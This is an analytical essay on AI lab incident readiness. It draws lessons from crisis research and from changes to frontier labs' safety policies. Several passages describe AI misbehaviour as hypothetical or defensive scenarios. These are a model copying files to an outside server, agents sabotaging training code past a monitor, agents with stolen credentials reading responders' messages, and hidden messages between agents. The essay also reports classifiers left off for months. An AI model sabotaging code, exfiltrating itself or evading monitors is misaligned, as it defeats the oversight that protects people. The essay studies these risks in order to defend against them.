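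This was a failure of sensitivity to operations. Even excellent classifiers would have made no difference, because nobody was checking that they were on. One remedy is to send a harmless test request through every route to the models each day and confirm that the filter blocks it. This works only for routes somebody has thought of, and the February report had missed the one involved here.

Comparing totals would have been more likely to work. If Anthropic had subtracted the number of exchanges its classifiers screened from the number its models handled, the difference would have included an average of about 400,000 a day from these platforms. Staff would first have had to account for customers with legitimate exemptions, but they wouldn't have needed to know what they were looking for.

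Another problem on the same platforms shows that a fast response helps little if the lab notices late. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models for unauthorised purposes. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the route had already been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it had given access to Mythos Preview without any blocking by biological classifiers.

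To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap and acknowledged "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is an example of preoccupation with failure, though it came eleven months late. The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. As with the nurses, we can't tell from this which lab makes the fewest mistakes.

### How well does the research fit an AI lab?

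The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues argued in 2009 that the Berkeley organisations had an easier job than the theory implies, because their technology was well understood and changed slowly, and a carrier on a peacetime exercise can stop landing planes in bad weather. Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety, since every part of a system can work as specified and still contribute to an accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI, where developers mostly test the model and pay less attention to the organisation around it, a point the classifier gap supports.

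The carriers' technology was not completely stable, however. Rochlin and colleagues note that after 1946, crews had to relearn their work for jets and then for angled decks, mostly at sea. Even now, after a carrier has been in the shipyard, its crew spends weeks handling individual aircraft, then gradually adds more before returning to full operations. When the Navy once shortened this period by two weeks to save money, the ship had to finish its training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment.

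A lab could introduce a new model in the same way, starting with one agent on one project, then ten, then a hundred, and practising a shutdown at each step. But if this takes six weeks and a new model arrives every four months, the lab spends about a third of its time working up to normal use.

Competition makes that hard to accept. Kroll and colleagues list permanent rush work, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news" among the conditions for disaster that they see across the technology industry. They argue from examples and don't measure how common these conditions are in frontier labs. The *Columbia* accident shows that even a government agency with no commercial rival can let a launch date influence its view of a danger.

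Raemon, who helps run the forum LessWrong, made a related argument in 2023 about labs that plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. The plan works only if the lab is willing to stop whenever the next step looks too dangerous, and Raemon doubts that most organisations could do this. Careful procedures are annoying, so people get round them, and the signs that it is time to stop may be subtle. During a pause, managers also have to find work for idle researchers, and those who disagree with the decision can take their knowledge to a less careful company.

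Raemon therefore wants labs to make organisational reliability one of their top three priorities, and to start early. One American hospital group needed about eight years to reduce its rate of serious safety events. The argument rests largely on Raemon's own experience of trying to change organisations, and it is partly out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. But those pauses were for weeks or had a planned review date, while Raemon's harder test is whether a lab could stop indefinitely.

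One reader replied that chip designers and makers of self-driving cars are a better model for labs than aircraft carriers. Like labs, they build something new against a deadline, and a serious fault can cost them billions. Many have a separate testing team, often larger than the design team, that tries to find as many important faults as possible. They then release the product in stages, for instance by letting a car drive only in certain areas and weather. This approach suits labs better when the problem is the model itself. The testing team would also need permission to test the lab as well as the model in order to catch a filter that somebody has left switched off.

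## What does crisis management show about plans, training and improvisation?

Even a good testing team will miss some faults, and the lab then depends on its plans, its training and its staff's ability to improvise. Research on oil spills, epidemics and other disasters covers all three. Plans have helped most when they produced things people could use in an emergency, such as equipment or legal powers. Training improves performance in exercises, but there is much less evidence from real crises. The best-known improvisers had more to work with than the stories about them suggest.

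### Plans that could not work

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, which represents the owners of the Alaska pipeline, was responsible for the first response and had a 248-page plan for it. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) found that maps and equipment lists filled perhaps two-thirds of the plan. The plan described only two spills in any detail, and Alyeska had included the larger one because state regulators insisted.

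| | Alyeska's large-spill scenario | What happened in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | Seas under 5 feet, winds of 5 knots | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles an hour by the third day |
| Booms (floating barriers) | On site within 5 hours | Around the ship after at least 35 hours |
| Coordination | All agencies work together without confusion | Officials hesitated to decide anything on their own |
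| Result | 5 percent of the oil stays in the environment | Oil on almost 1,100 miles of shoreline after two weeks |

The plan assumed even lighter winds for the large spill than for the small one. The barge that should have carried the booms was empty because Alyeska was about to replace it. Responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but needed nearly 500,000. Alyeska had once employed a team that worked only on spill preparation and response, but in the early 1980s it gave the team other main duties.

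In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke later called such plans "fantasy documents", meaning plans that have no chance of working but reassure the public and the organisation that somebody is in control. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, he told Grist (2010) that there is no effective response to a large spill on the open sea, and that an honest plan would have to admit this. He had once made the same argument at a conference of regulators and oil companies. Afterwards, a man quietly told him that he was probably right, but that "we kind of have to pretend".

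Clarke doesn't think all contingency plans are like this, and he praises those of airlines and much of the chemical industry. He also picked a plan that had failed, and some people in Alaska believed that a faster crew could have contained the oil during the calm first two days. But the shortage of dispersant was a problem either way, and anyone could have found it before the spill by comparing the amount in storage with the amount a large spill would need.

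A lab can check its own plans in the same way. If it plans to stop every copy of a model within an hour, staff can try this on an ordinary day and time it. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to find and shut down every version of its research model.

### Did better-prepared countries do better?

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5. COVID-19 appeared within months, which gave researchers an unusually direct test of the scores.

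The first results, published by Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, showed that countries with higher scores tended to have more reported deaths per million people by July 1, 2020. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After the researchers accounted for other factors, particularly the share of people aged 65 and over, the score no longer predicted deaths. It also did little to predict how soon a country found its first case, which depended mostly on how many travellers arrived from China.

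There were two good objections. Countries with better laboratories count more of their deaths from the virus, and rich countries have more old people, whom it was far more likely to kill. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both. They took estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, and divided each country's total by the number it would have had if its people had died at the American rate for their age. A country that had 10,000 excess deaths, but would have had 20,000 at American rates, gets a ratio of 0.5.

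The correlation between the GHS Index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths. But Ledesma and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. According to the GHS Index website, some of them also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

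The direction of the correlation with reported deaths also depended on when it was measured. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that across the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) report the most damaging finding for the index in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Across 59 countries, higher scores again went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but most of the relationship disappeared when they compared advanced economies only with each other, and emerging economies only with each other. Much of what the index measured seems to have been the general advantages of a rich, well-run country. The figures from Ledesma and colleagues support this interpretation.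 Their death ratio had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness, −0.27 with emergency planning, and −0.12 with the score for practising response plans. The last of these could easily be chance.

So the early claim that preparedness was useless, or even harmful, was wrong, but there is still no good evidence that a country could have saved many lives just by raising its score. The index recorded what resources a government had, but the results also depended on whether the government used them. Anyone who grades AI labs on their safety frameworks will have the same difficulty. A rich, well-staffed lab will probably score well and handle incidents well, and it will be hard to tell whether the framework helped much.

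### Where planning helped

Most research on planning concerns ordinary performance rather than disasters. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation between planning and performance was 0.23, a small to moderate relationship that would account for about 5 percent of the differences in performance.

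Formal planning, in which an organisation analyses its situation, sets goals and writes down how to reach them, had the strongest link with performance. Weighing many alternatives before choosing had a link about as strong. Involving a wide range of stakeholders had a significantly weaker link, although a lab might still want their views for other reasons. Planning was most closely related to whether organisations achieved their goals and hardly related to efficiency. That pattern suits a safety roadmap, whose purpose is to get difficult work finished even if it costs more.

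The true effect is probably smaller. In most of the studies, the same survey supplied the ratings of both planning and results, so managers who were proud of one may have overrated the other. Studies with separate sources found weaker links. One of two statistical tests also suggested that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. In an older analysis, *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research* (2006), which used a different scale, the estimate fell from 0.257 to 0.109 after a correction for missing studies, and the corrected estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Part of the link may also arise because successful organisations have more time to plan.

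The largest of these analyses, *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2022), covers 183 samples. It found a stronger link between planning and performance in organisations that faced high uncertainty, which contradicts the common argument that planning only works in stable conditions. The result depended on how researchers measured planning and performance. Perhaps people who expect change benefit more from thinking about it in advance. But the studies cover outcomes such as profits and public services, so they are better evidence for having a roadmap than for any claim that it will prevent a rare catastrophe.

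South Korea is a more relevant example. In 2015, a traveller brought home MERS, a coronavirus, and it spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government was slow to say which hospitals had cases. Afterwards, legislators gave health officials the power to trace patients through phone locations and card payments, and required them to publish where infected people had been. The country also created a fast way to approve new diagnostic tests in an emergency.

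South Korean officials used both in 2020. On January 27, when the country had four confirmed COVID-19 cases, they met test manufacturers and promised quick approval. They approved the first test about a week later, and by the end of February the country could test more than 10,000 people a day. The United States had a more highly rated system, but a faulty government test and slow approval of alternatives delayed its testing for most of February.

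The Korean reforms worked without anyone predicting COVID-19. A fast approval route is useful for any new virus, and it took a long time to set up because it needed legislation. Planning and rapid response were therefore part of the same project, and the surprise outbreak in 2015 had created the political will for it. The reforms also compromised some patients' privacy, because officials published so much detail about their movements that neighbours could identify them. South Korea had prepared for another respiratory coronavirus, which is close to what it got, but a lab can't count on its next surprise being so similar to its last one.

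### What debriefs and exercises can show

A debrief, or after-action review, is a structured discussion in which the people involved in a recent event work out what happened and what they will do differently. The US Army has used debriefs for decades, and the evidence for them is better than the evidence for most management advice.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people or teams. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, a large effect for a meeting that lasted about 18 minutes. Without the three most extreme studies, the average was 0.54. Muñoz (2022) notes that the psychologists Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur later got a larger figure, 0.79.

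The 2013 result was an effect of 0.67, which means that an average participant with a debrief does better than about 75 percent of those without one, or 25 percentage points above the middle. The published percentages all fit this calculation. People often quote the result as a 25 percent improvement, but it doesn't mean that a team will make 25 percent fewer mistakes or finish 25 percent faster.

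The details offer some guidance on how to run a debrief:

| Kind of debrief or measure | Samples | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 |
| After a simulation | 40 | 0.70 |
| After real work | 6 | 0.56 |

Using a facilitator for debriefs would be sensible, but two samples are too few to show that a lab needs one. Video and other aids made little difference. Debriefs helped teams most when they discussed the whole team and researchers measured the whole team's performance. Studies that relied on someone's opinion of performance found an effect of 1.07, compared with 0.58 for those that used objective measures, so a lab should time its responders instead of asking whether they feel faster.

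Only 6 of the 46 samples came from real work, and most real work is not done in a crisis. The research shows that people who discuss a task do better when they repeat it or do something like it, but this doesn't establish that they will cope with an emergency none of them has seen.

Emergency exercises are meant to prepare people for that step. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* divides them into discussions, in which people talk through what they would do, and operations, in which they practise doing it. Exercises let staff learn the plan and let the organisation find the gaps in it.

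The evidence on exercises is weaker than the evidence on debriefs. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* reviewed 15 articles, ten of which described and evaluated only one exercise each. Many evaluations rely on participants' opinions. After the pandemic exercises in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85 percent of participants in Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared, but nobody had yet tested whether they were.

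*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers programmes in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, comes closer to a real test. Countries that had practised together reported that this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. That is encouraging, though the countries were judging themselves. Participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is a worry for a lab that hopes to use exercises to find what its plan is missing.

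Better evidence is hard to get because large emergencies are rare, as *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out. Suppose untrained teams mishandle 40 percent of serious incidents, and training reduces this to 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large an effect by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 80 incidents handled by trained teams and another 80 by untrained ones. Frontier labs have disclosed only a handful of serious incidents. For years to come, a lab will have to judge its training by how well people do in exercises, which may not resemble real incidents.

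### Fukushima Daini and Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami hit two Japanese nuclear plants about 12 kilometres apart, both run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. At Fukushima Daini, where all four reactors had been running, workers brought them all to a safe shutdown by March 15.

Daini has become a popular case study in leadership. The tsunami flooded the pumps that carried heat away from its four reactors, leaving three without proper cooling. *How the other Fukushima plant survived* (Gulati, 2014) credits the superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, with keeping decisions focused on cooling and structural soundness. Before asking people to go outside, Masuda wrote the size and timing of the aftershocks on a whiteboard so they could see that the danger was falling. About 200 workers then laid roughly nine kilometres of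 heavy cable by hand in under two days, to bring power from a building that still had it. When pressure in one reactor rose faster than expected, they changed the order of the work.

Nakanishi (2022), in *The Crisis Response at the Other FUKUSHIMA*, attributes the plant's survival partly to sensemaking and psychological safety (people could speak up without fear). Both probably helped. The leader used the whiteboard to give people the evidence instead of telling them to be calm, and the crew at Mann Gulch had nothing like it.

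But the two plants had not suffered the same damage:

| | Daini | Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the tsunami | About 9 metres | About 13 metres or more |
| Outside electricity | One line still worked | None |
| Control rooms | Lights and instruments worked | Several were dark, with instruments dead |
| Outcome | Four safe shutdowns | Three meltdowns and several explosions |

Daiichi's workers also improvised. They connected car batteries to the instruments to get readings and used fire engines to pump seawater into the reactors. They did this in the dark, amid rising radiation, and later among debris from explosions. If the staff of the two plants had changed places that morning, Daiichi would very likely still have melted down. Masuda's team had the information to choose well and the time to act because one power line still worked.

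Onagawa, a third plant in the tsunami's path, was the closest of the three to the epicentre, and the wave there was about as high as at Daiichi. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, after an engineer argued decades earlier for much more height than the records seemed to require. The plant shut down safely and sheltered hundreds of local people who had lost their homes.

In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach Daiichi, but managers asked for more research instead of building defences. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that the company and regulators could have prevented (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2014). TEPCO had time to move some generators and batteries uphill in the three years before the accident, though it might not have had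 time to build a full sea wall.

The comparison supports long-range planning at least as strongly as it supports brave improvisation. It also suggests planning to protect resources that would be useful in many different emergencies. Nobody at Daini had foreseen needing nine kilometres of cable, but a surviving source of power was useful whatever the staff needed to do next.

### Rebuilding New York's emergency centre

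In 1999, New York City opened a well-equipped emergency operations centre on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, where city agencies were supposed to coordinate in a disaster. Staff had to evacuate it during the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the building collapsed that afternoon.

Officials first worked from temporary rooms, including the police academy. By September 14 they had opened a larger centre on Pier 92, a cruise ship terminal on the Hudson River. They had to find computers, phones, furniture and maps for dozens of agencies, many of which had never had a place in the old centre. The mapping operation grew much larger because rescuers needed to know where fires were still burning under the rubble and which structures were unstable.

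The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who observed the response, argue that the city had lost its building but kept its emergency organisation. People who had worked and trained together knew who needed to sit near whom and what information each agency would want. They could rebuild the centre from memory and change its layout as the work changed.

They also had some luck that came from planning. The city had booked Pier 92 for a September 12 exercise in distributing medicine after a biological attack, so the space was available and some of the people and supplies were already on their way. The exercise was for a different kind of emergency and never took place, but the preparations for it were still useful.

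The city put its emergency centre next to the World Trade Center even though terrorists had bombed the complex in 1993 and critics had objected to the location. The centre was no use during the worst hours of the emergency, and the city had no equivalent backup ready. The city's staff improvised skilfully, but a less exposed site would have prevented the problem they had to solve.

### Fixed roles in a changing structure

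Firefighters in California developed the incident command system in the 1970s, after wildfires in which agencies had used different terms, radios and chains of command. It is meant to let strangers form a working organisation quickly. A single incident commander runs the response and can add four sections as it grows: operations does the work, planning keeps track of the situation, logistics finds people and supplies, and finance and administration handles costs and records.

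Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley researchers on high-reliability organisations, and Gregory Bigley studied how a large Californian fire department used the system. In a 2001 article, they argue that the system is reliable because its roles are standard while its structure keeps changing. The first officer to arrive takes command, even if junior, and fills only the roles the incident needs. People switch roles as the work changes. A specialist may temporarily make the decisions when a problem falls within their expertise, but the commander remains responsible. If the approach is failing, the commander can pull everyone back and start again with a different structure.

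Bigley and Roberts also found that the department let crews improvise within limits. Crews could use tools in unusual ways or depart from a routine, as long as they kept to the overall strategy and told others what they were doing. If one crew enters a burning building while another is spraying water into it from outside, each crew's action may be reasonable, but together they can kill someone. Firefighters call unauthorised action of this kind "freelancing" and take it very seriously.

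Suppose an engineer at a lab sees signs at 2 a.m. that a model has been copying files to an outside server. The engineer becomes the incident commander and, for the first ten minutes, does every other job too. When three colleagues join, one starts stopping the model's runs, one records what the team knows, and one calls the company that owns the server. By 8 a.m. there are 25 people, and a security manager takes over command after a short briefing. If the team then finds that an intruder used a stolen password and the model copied nothing, the manager can send the alignment researchers home and bring in people who investigate intrusions. At every stage one person is in charge, and a newcomer can find out who it is by asking.

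The study covers a single department that was good at its job, so it can't show how much of the success came from the system. Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre later examined the use of incident command in several disasters. They found that it worked well among people who had trained in it and trusted each other, and poorly with volunteers and agencies that had not. The September 11 attacks in New York showed the limits of a system that only some people use, as the police and fire departments ran largely separate operations at the World Trade Center. The 9/11 Commission recommended that emergency agencies across the country adopt incident command.

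Labs would have less trouble adopting the Incident Command System than a city does, because all the responders work for one employer. Software companies have used versions of it for years to deal with outages, and Google's engineers, for example, based their procedure on it. A lab could use the same roles for a failed server and a misbehaving model, so that people practise them every few weeks on minor problems.

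### What carries over to a lab

Preparations that don't depend on the exact hazard are the most likely to help in a new kind of crisis. South Korea's fast approval of tests was useful against an unknown virus, and incident command works for floods as well as fires. A lab can make similar preparations without knowing what the next model will do. These include authority to stop a model, a current list of where every copy is running, logs that the model can't alter, and contacts at other companies.

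A lab can also stage realistic emergencies for training, whereas an oil company can't spill 200,000 barrels to train its crew. The lab can replay the records of a real incident, or train a small model to misbehave and run it on isolated machines while a response team tries to work out what is wrong. With a few dozen of these exercises a year, it could measure whether debriefs make its responders faster. Real emergencies would still be too few for a proper comparison.

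An exercise for AI incidents can only cover misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of. Firefighters have less of this problem because they have centuries of experience with how fire behaves, so a training fire is a reasonable guide to the next real one. An AI team that practises on hidden messages between agents will become good at finding them, but may also be more likely to mistakenly see them in an incident that doesn't involve any.

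Debriefs become less reliable too, because people need to know whether a decision was right before they can learn from it. Firefighters who choose the wrong tactic usually see the building burn, but a lab that releases a model after a hurried check without incident may not know whether the check was good or the lab was lucky. NASA drew the wrong lesson from its safe landings before *Columbia* in this way. A lab should debrief its successes as carefully as its failures, and ask what would have happened if the model had been slightly more capable or the alert had come on a Saturday.

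New hazards can also take away the tools that responders rely on, as the tsunami did at Daiichi. At a lab, the most likely case is that staff use the latest model to search logs, write code and investigate incidents, then have to lock it because they suspect it caused the incident. Agents with stolen credentials might also be able to read the response team's messages. The equivalent of Daini's one working power line would be an older, well-tested model on separate machines, another way to communicate, and enough people who can still read the logs themselves.

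An easy way to practise for this is to take something away in every exercise. The organisers might declare the newest model unavailable, send the most experienced responder home, or switch off the dashboard that lists the model's running copies. The team would still not know what the next surprise will be, but if they find that only one engineer can locate all the copies without the dashboard, the lab can train a second one that week.

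## Can a lab keep its plans flexible and still be held to them?

Exercises like these give a lab good reasons to change its plans, but it may also change them for bad reasons, under commercial pressure. Outsiders find it hard to tell which kind is at work, because a company that drops a burdensome promise can always say, and may even believe, that it has learned something. A lab can make its changes easier to judge by writing down in advance what evidence would lead it to change a plan and who would decide. The labs have published few such rules. In December 2026, anyone who wanted to hold them to their commitments depended mainly on a California law, a European code and a few evaluators to whom the labs had given access.

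### The promise Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the measures weren't ready. GovAI points out that Anthropic removed this language from the version that took effect on February 24.

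Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also wanted to remove the pressure to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, which is an easy condition to meet in a close race. GovAI complains that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

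The change is hard to attribute to learning alone. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the footnote suggests that it had thought about them. It did learn that governments were not about to impose the same rule on everyone, which Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, cited as a consideration. But the promise was also about to become much harder to keep, and a company that wanted to escape it for that reason would have made the same change.

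Some of the later changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose part of its board.

### The rewritten thresholds

The thresholds are a better test, because the dates are public. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In it, the company would have identified the main risks from misaligned models and explained how it had reduced them.

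On February 10, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later, the company removed the threshold and kept only the much higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It no longer promises an affirmative case, though it recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" for safety at the higher threshold.

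Anthropic therefore removed a threshold just as its models were approaching it. In its defence, it had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly beyond Opus 4.5, so it was doing much of the analysis anyway. A threshold that nobody can measure is also a poor trigger. But a lab that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold can act as though it has, as Anthropic did for biological weapons risks in May 2025.

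Without explanation, Anthropic also dropped cyber operations from the policy, where it had only ever listed them as something to keep assessing. On the same day, its staff began using Mythos Preview, the model it later withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic made that decision well without a rule, but the policy would not have helped anyone predict what the company would do about hacking.

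In April, Anthropic clarified its remaining AI research threshold, which readers had found ambiguous. The company specified that the threshold meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. In thezvi's reading of the August risk report, Anthropic had by then replaced several simple definitions with more detailed ones. Detailed definitions make a threshold easier to check, but the company that writes them also builds the models they apply to.

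Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic about this threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Months later, METR questioned whether the July models were still below the threshold.

### Two verdicts

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were rather negative about Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive. They think the company had three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the footnote, or drop it openly. The second option would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

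They still consider this a real loss, because a pause would have shown governments that a leading lab considered the danger serious. A risk report in which the lab admits the danger but justifies releasing the model anyway will attract less attention. They add that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic has done more since then. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law with five elements, including risk assessments, outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

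The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. He argues that "maximum flexibility means requiring maximum trust", because Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes and decides for itself whether it has made a strong argument for safety. Even people who trust Anthropic may not want OpenAI or Meta to judge their own safety arguments this way. He also feared that Anthropic would no longer preserve its ability to pause, or even consider pausing.

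The delay Anthropic announced in November suggests that this fear was too pessimistic. But the policy did not require that delay and will not require the next one, so his point about trust stands. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's policy director, who warned that without clear lines, risk could rise by small steps in a "frog-boiling effect".

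### Planning for the plan to change

Planners in other fields have long looked for a middle ground between making rigid promises and asking to be trusted. In 1993, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND described assumption-based planning, a method they had developed for the US Army. The planner lists the assumptions behind a plan and looks for those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change a lot if they failed) and vulnerable (they could fail within the life of the plan). For each one, the planner chooses a signpost, which is an observable sign that the assumption is failing. The planner also looks for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

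Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues developed a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, for Dutch water management and published it in 2013. They first identify the conditions under which each measure would stop working, which they call its tipping point. A dyke, for example, might protect a town until the sea has risen by half a metre. They then map the measures that could replace each one and the later choices that each replacement would rule out. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which the authority must start on the next measure, and it has to come well before the tipping point. If a new barrier takes 15 years to build, the authority must start at least 15 years before the sea is expected to overtop the dyke.

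London's flood defences show how this works in practice. The Environment Agency's 2012 plan for the Thames estuary sets out several possible courses of action to the end of the century and a schedule of reviews. In 2023, the agency moved the date for raising some of the river walls from 2065 to 2050. This was clearly not a retreat, because the agency had said beforehand what it would monitor and the change made its task harder.

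Sea level rises slowly, and a tide gauge keeps working when the water gets high. Labs' tests, however, stop measuring capability once models get good enough, and a new model can pass two triggers at once. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that false alarms create pressure to relax a trigger, while a trigger that comes too late lets harm build up. If nobody pays to keep the signposts up to date, they turn into periodic check-ins that give no warning. There is no published case of a lab using either method in full, so the argument for them rests on their logic and on their use elsewhere.

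### From first sign to changed plan

In this invented case, a lab lets AI agents edit the code that trains its next model. A second AI, the monitor, reads every edit and looks for sabotage. In January, the lab publishes this part of its plan:

| Part of the plan | What the lab writes |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The monitor catches nearly all sabotage |
| Signpost | How many of 200 planted attempts it misses each month |
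| First trigger | 5 percent missed: start building a different kind of monitor, which takes three months |
| Second trigger | 10 percent missed: the agents lose the right to edit training code that day |
| Rule for loosening | An outside evaluator must agree, and a looser limit never applies to the model that crossed the old one |

In January, the monitor misses 4 of the 200 attempts, or 2 percent. In April, the lab tests it on a new model and it misses 11, or 5.5 percent. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 percent. The lab starts on the second monitor anyway, because building one it doesn't need would be a small loss.

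In June, with a newer model, the monitor misses 24 attempts, or 12 percent. The agents lose their access the same afternoon, several weeks before the second monitor is ready. A research manager objects that some of the planted attempts are unrealistic and wants to raise the limit to 15 percent. Raising it could reflect what the lab has learned about the test or a retreat from its commitment, and the manager may not know which.

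The evaluator looks at all 200 attempts and agrees that 10 were faulty, including 4 that the monitor missed. That leaves 20 missed out of 190, or 10.5 percent, so the agents stay locked out. In July, the second monitor is ready, and the two together miss 5 attempts out of 200. The lab restores access and changes its plan to require both monitors and test them every two weeks, because the miss rate rose faster than it had expected.

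The manager was partly right, and the lab threw out the bad tests. The rule only prevented the lab from changing the limit for the model that had just failed. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its entry-level researcher threshold in February, but not for the models then approaching it.

A lab will sometimes need an exception, for instance if locking the agents out would also disable its security software. The lab should state any exception as prominently as the rule, because an exception can weaken a promise without many readers noticing, as Anthropic's old footnote shows.

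### Which parts of readiness can outsiders check?

A dated goal is fairly easy to check. Response capacity is harder, because a lab can claim to be ready for years before anything tests it. But several parts of it leave evidence:

| What to check | How an outsider could check it | How a lab could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Drill results | Choose the scenario and start it without notice | Rehearse an easy one first |
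| Time to decision | Compare the times of the first alert and the first order | Start the clock when managers hear about it |
| Reserved staff | Read rotas and work records for the past three months | Count people who are fully booked elsewhere |
| Authority to halt | Ask junior engineers what they may stop, and find out what happened to the last one who did | Grant it on paper and resent its use |
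| Published retrospectives | Compare them with the internal incident log | Publish only the incidents that ended well |

Averages can hide the most important result. Suppose a lab's responders stop the model in about 25 minutes in 11 of 12 drills, but take nine hours in the one that began on a Saturday. The lab could truthfully publish a median of about 25 minutes. It should also publish the slowest time, since AI agents are just as active at weekends.

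Of the five, only the retrospectives are visible to people outside the company without help. Outsiders can calculate that OpenAI took 22 days to stop the tests after the first security alert only because it published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's 186-page August risk report made two of the four risk ratings worse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One of them changed because the company discovered that some of its filters had been off for eleven months. A retrospective is more believable when it makes its publisher look worse, though readers still can't tell what it leaves out.

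The other four require someone inside the lab. Anthropic already has an outside party check each year whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, and staff can report violations anonymously. Letting that reviewer start a drill would be a small step.

### What the law requires

By December 2026, lawmakers had turned part of this into legal duties. Zhang and colleagues compare the rules in California, New York and the European Union. The table combines their account with the main terms of the laws themselves:

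| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for some other harms |
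| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year; publish any major change, with reasons, within 30 days | Text nearly identical to California's | Review it every year and send updates to the EU's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | Under the Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

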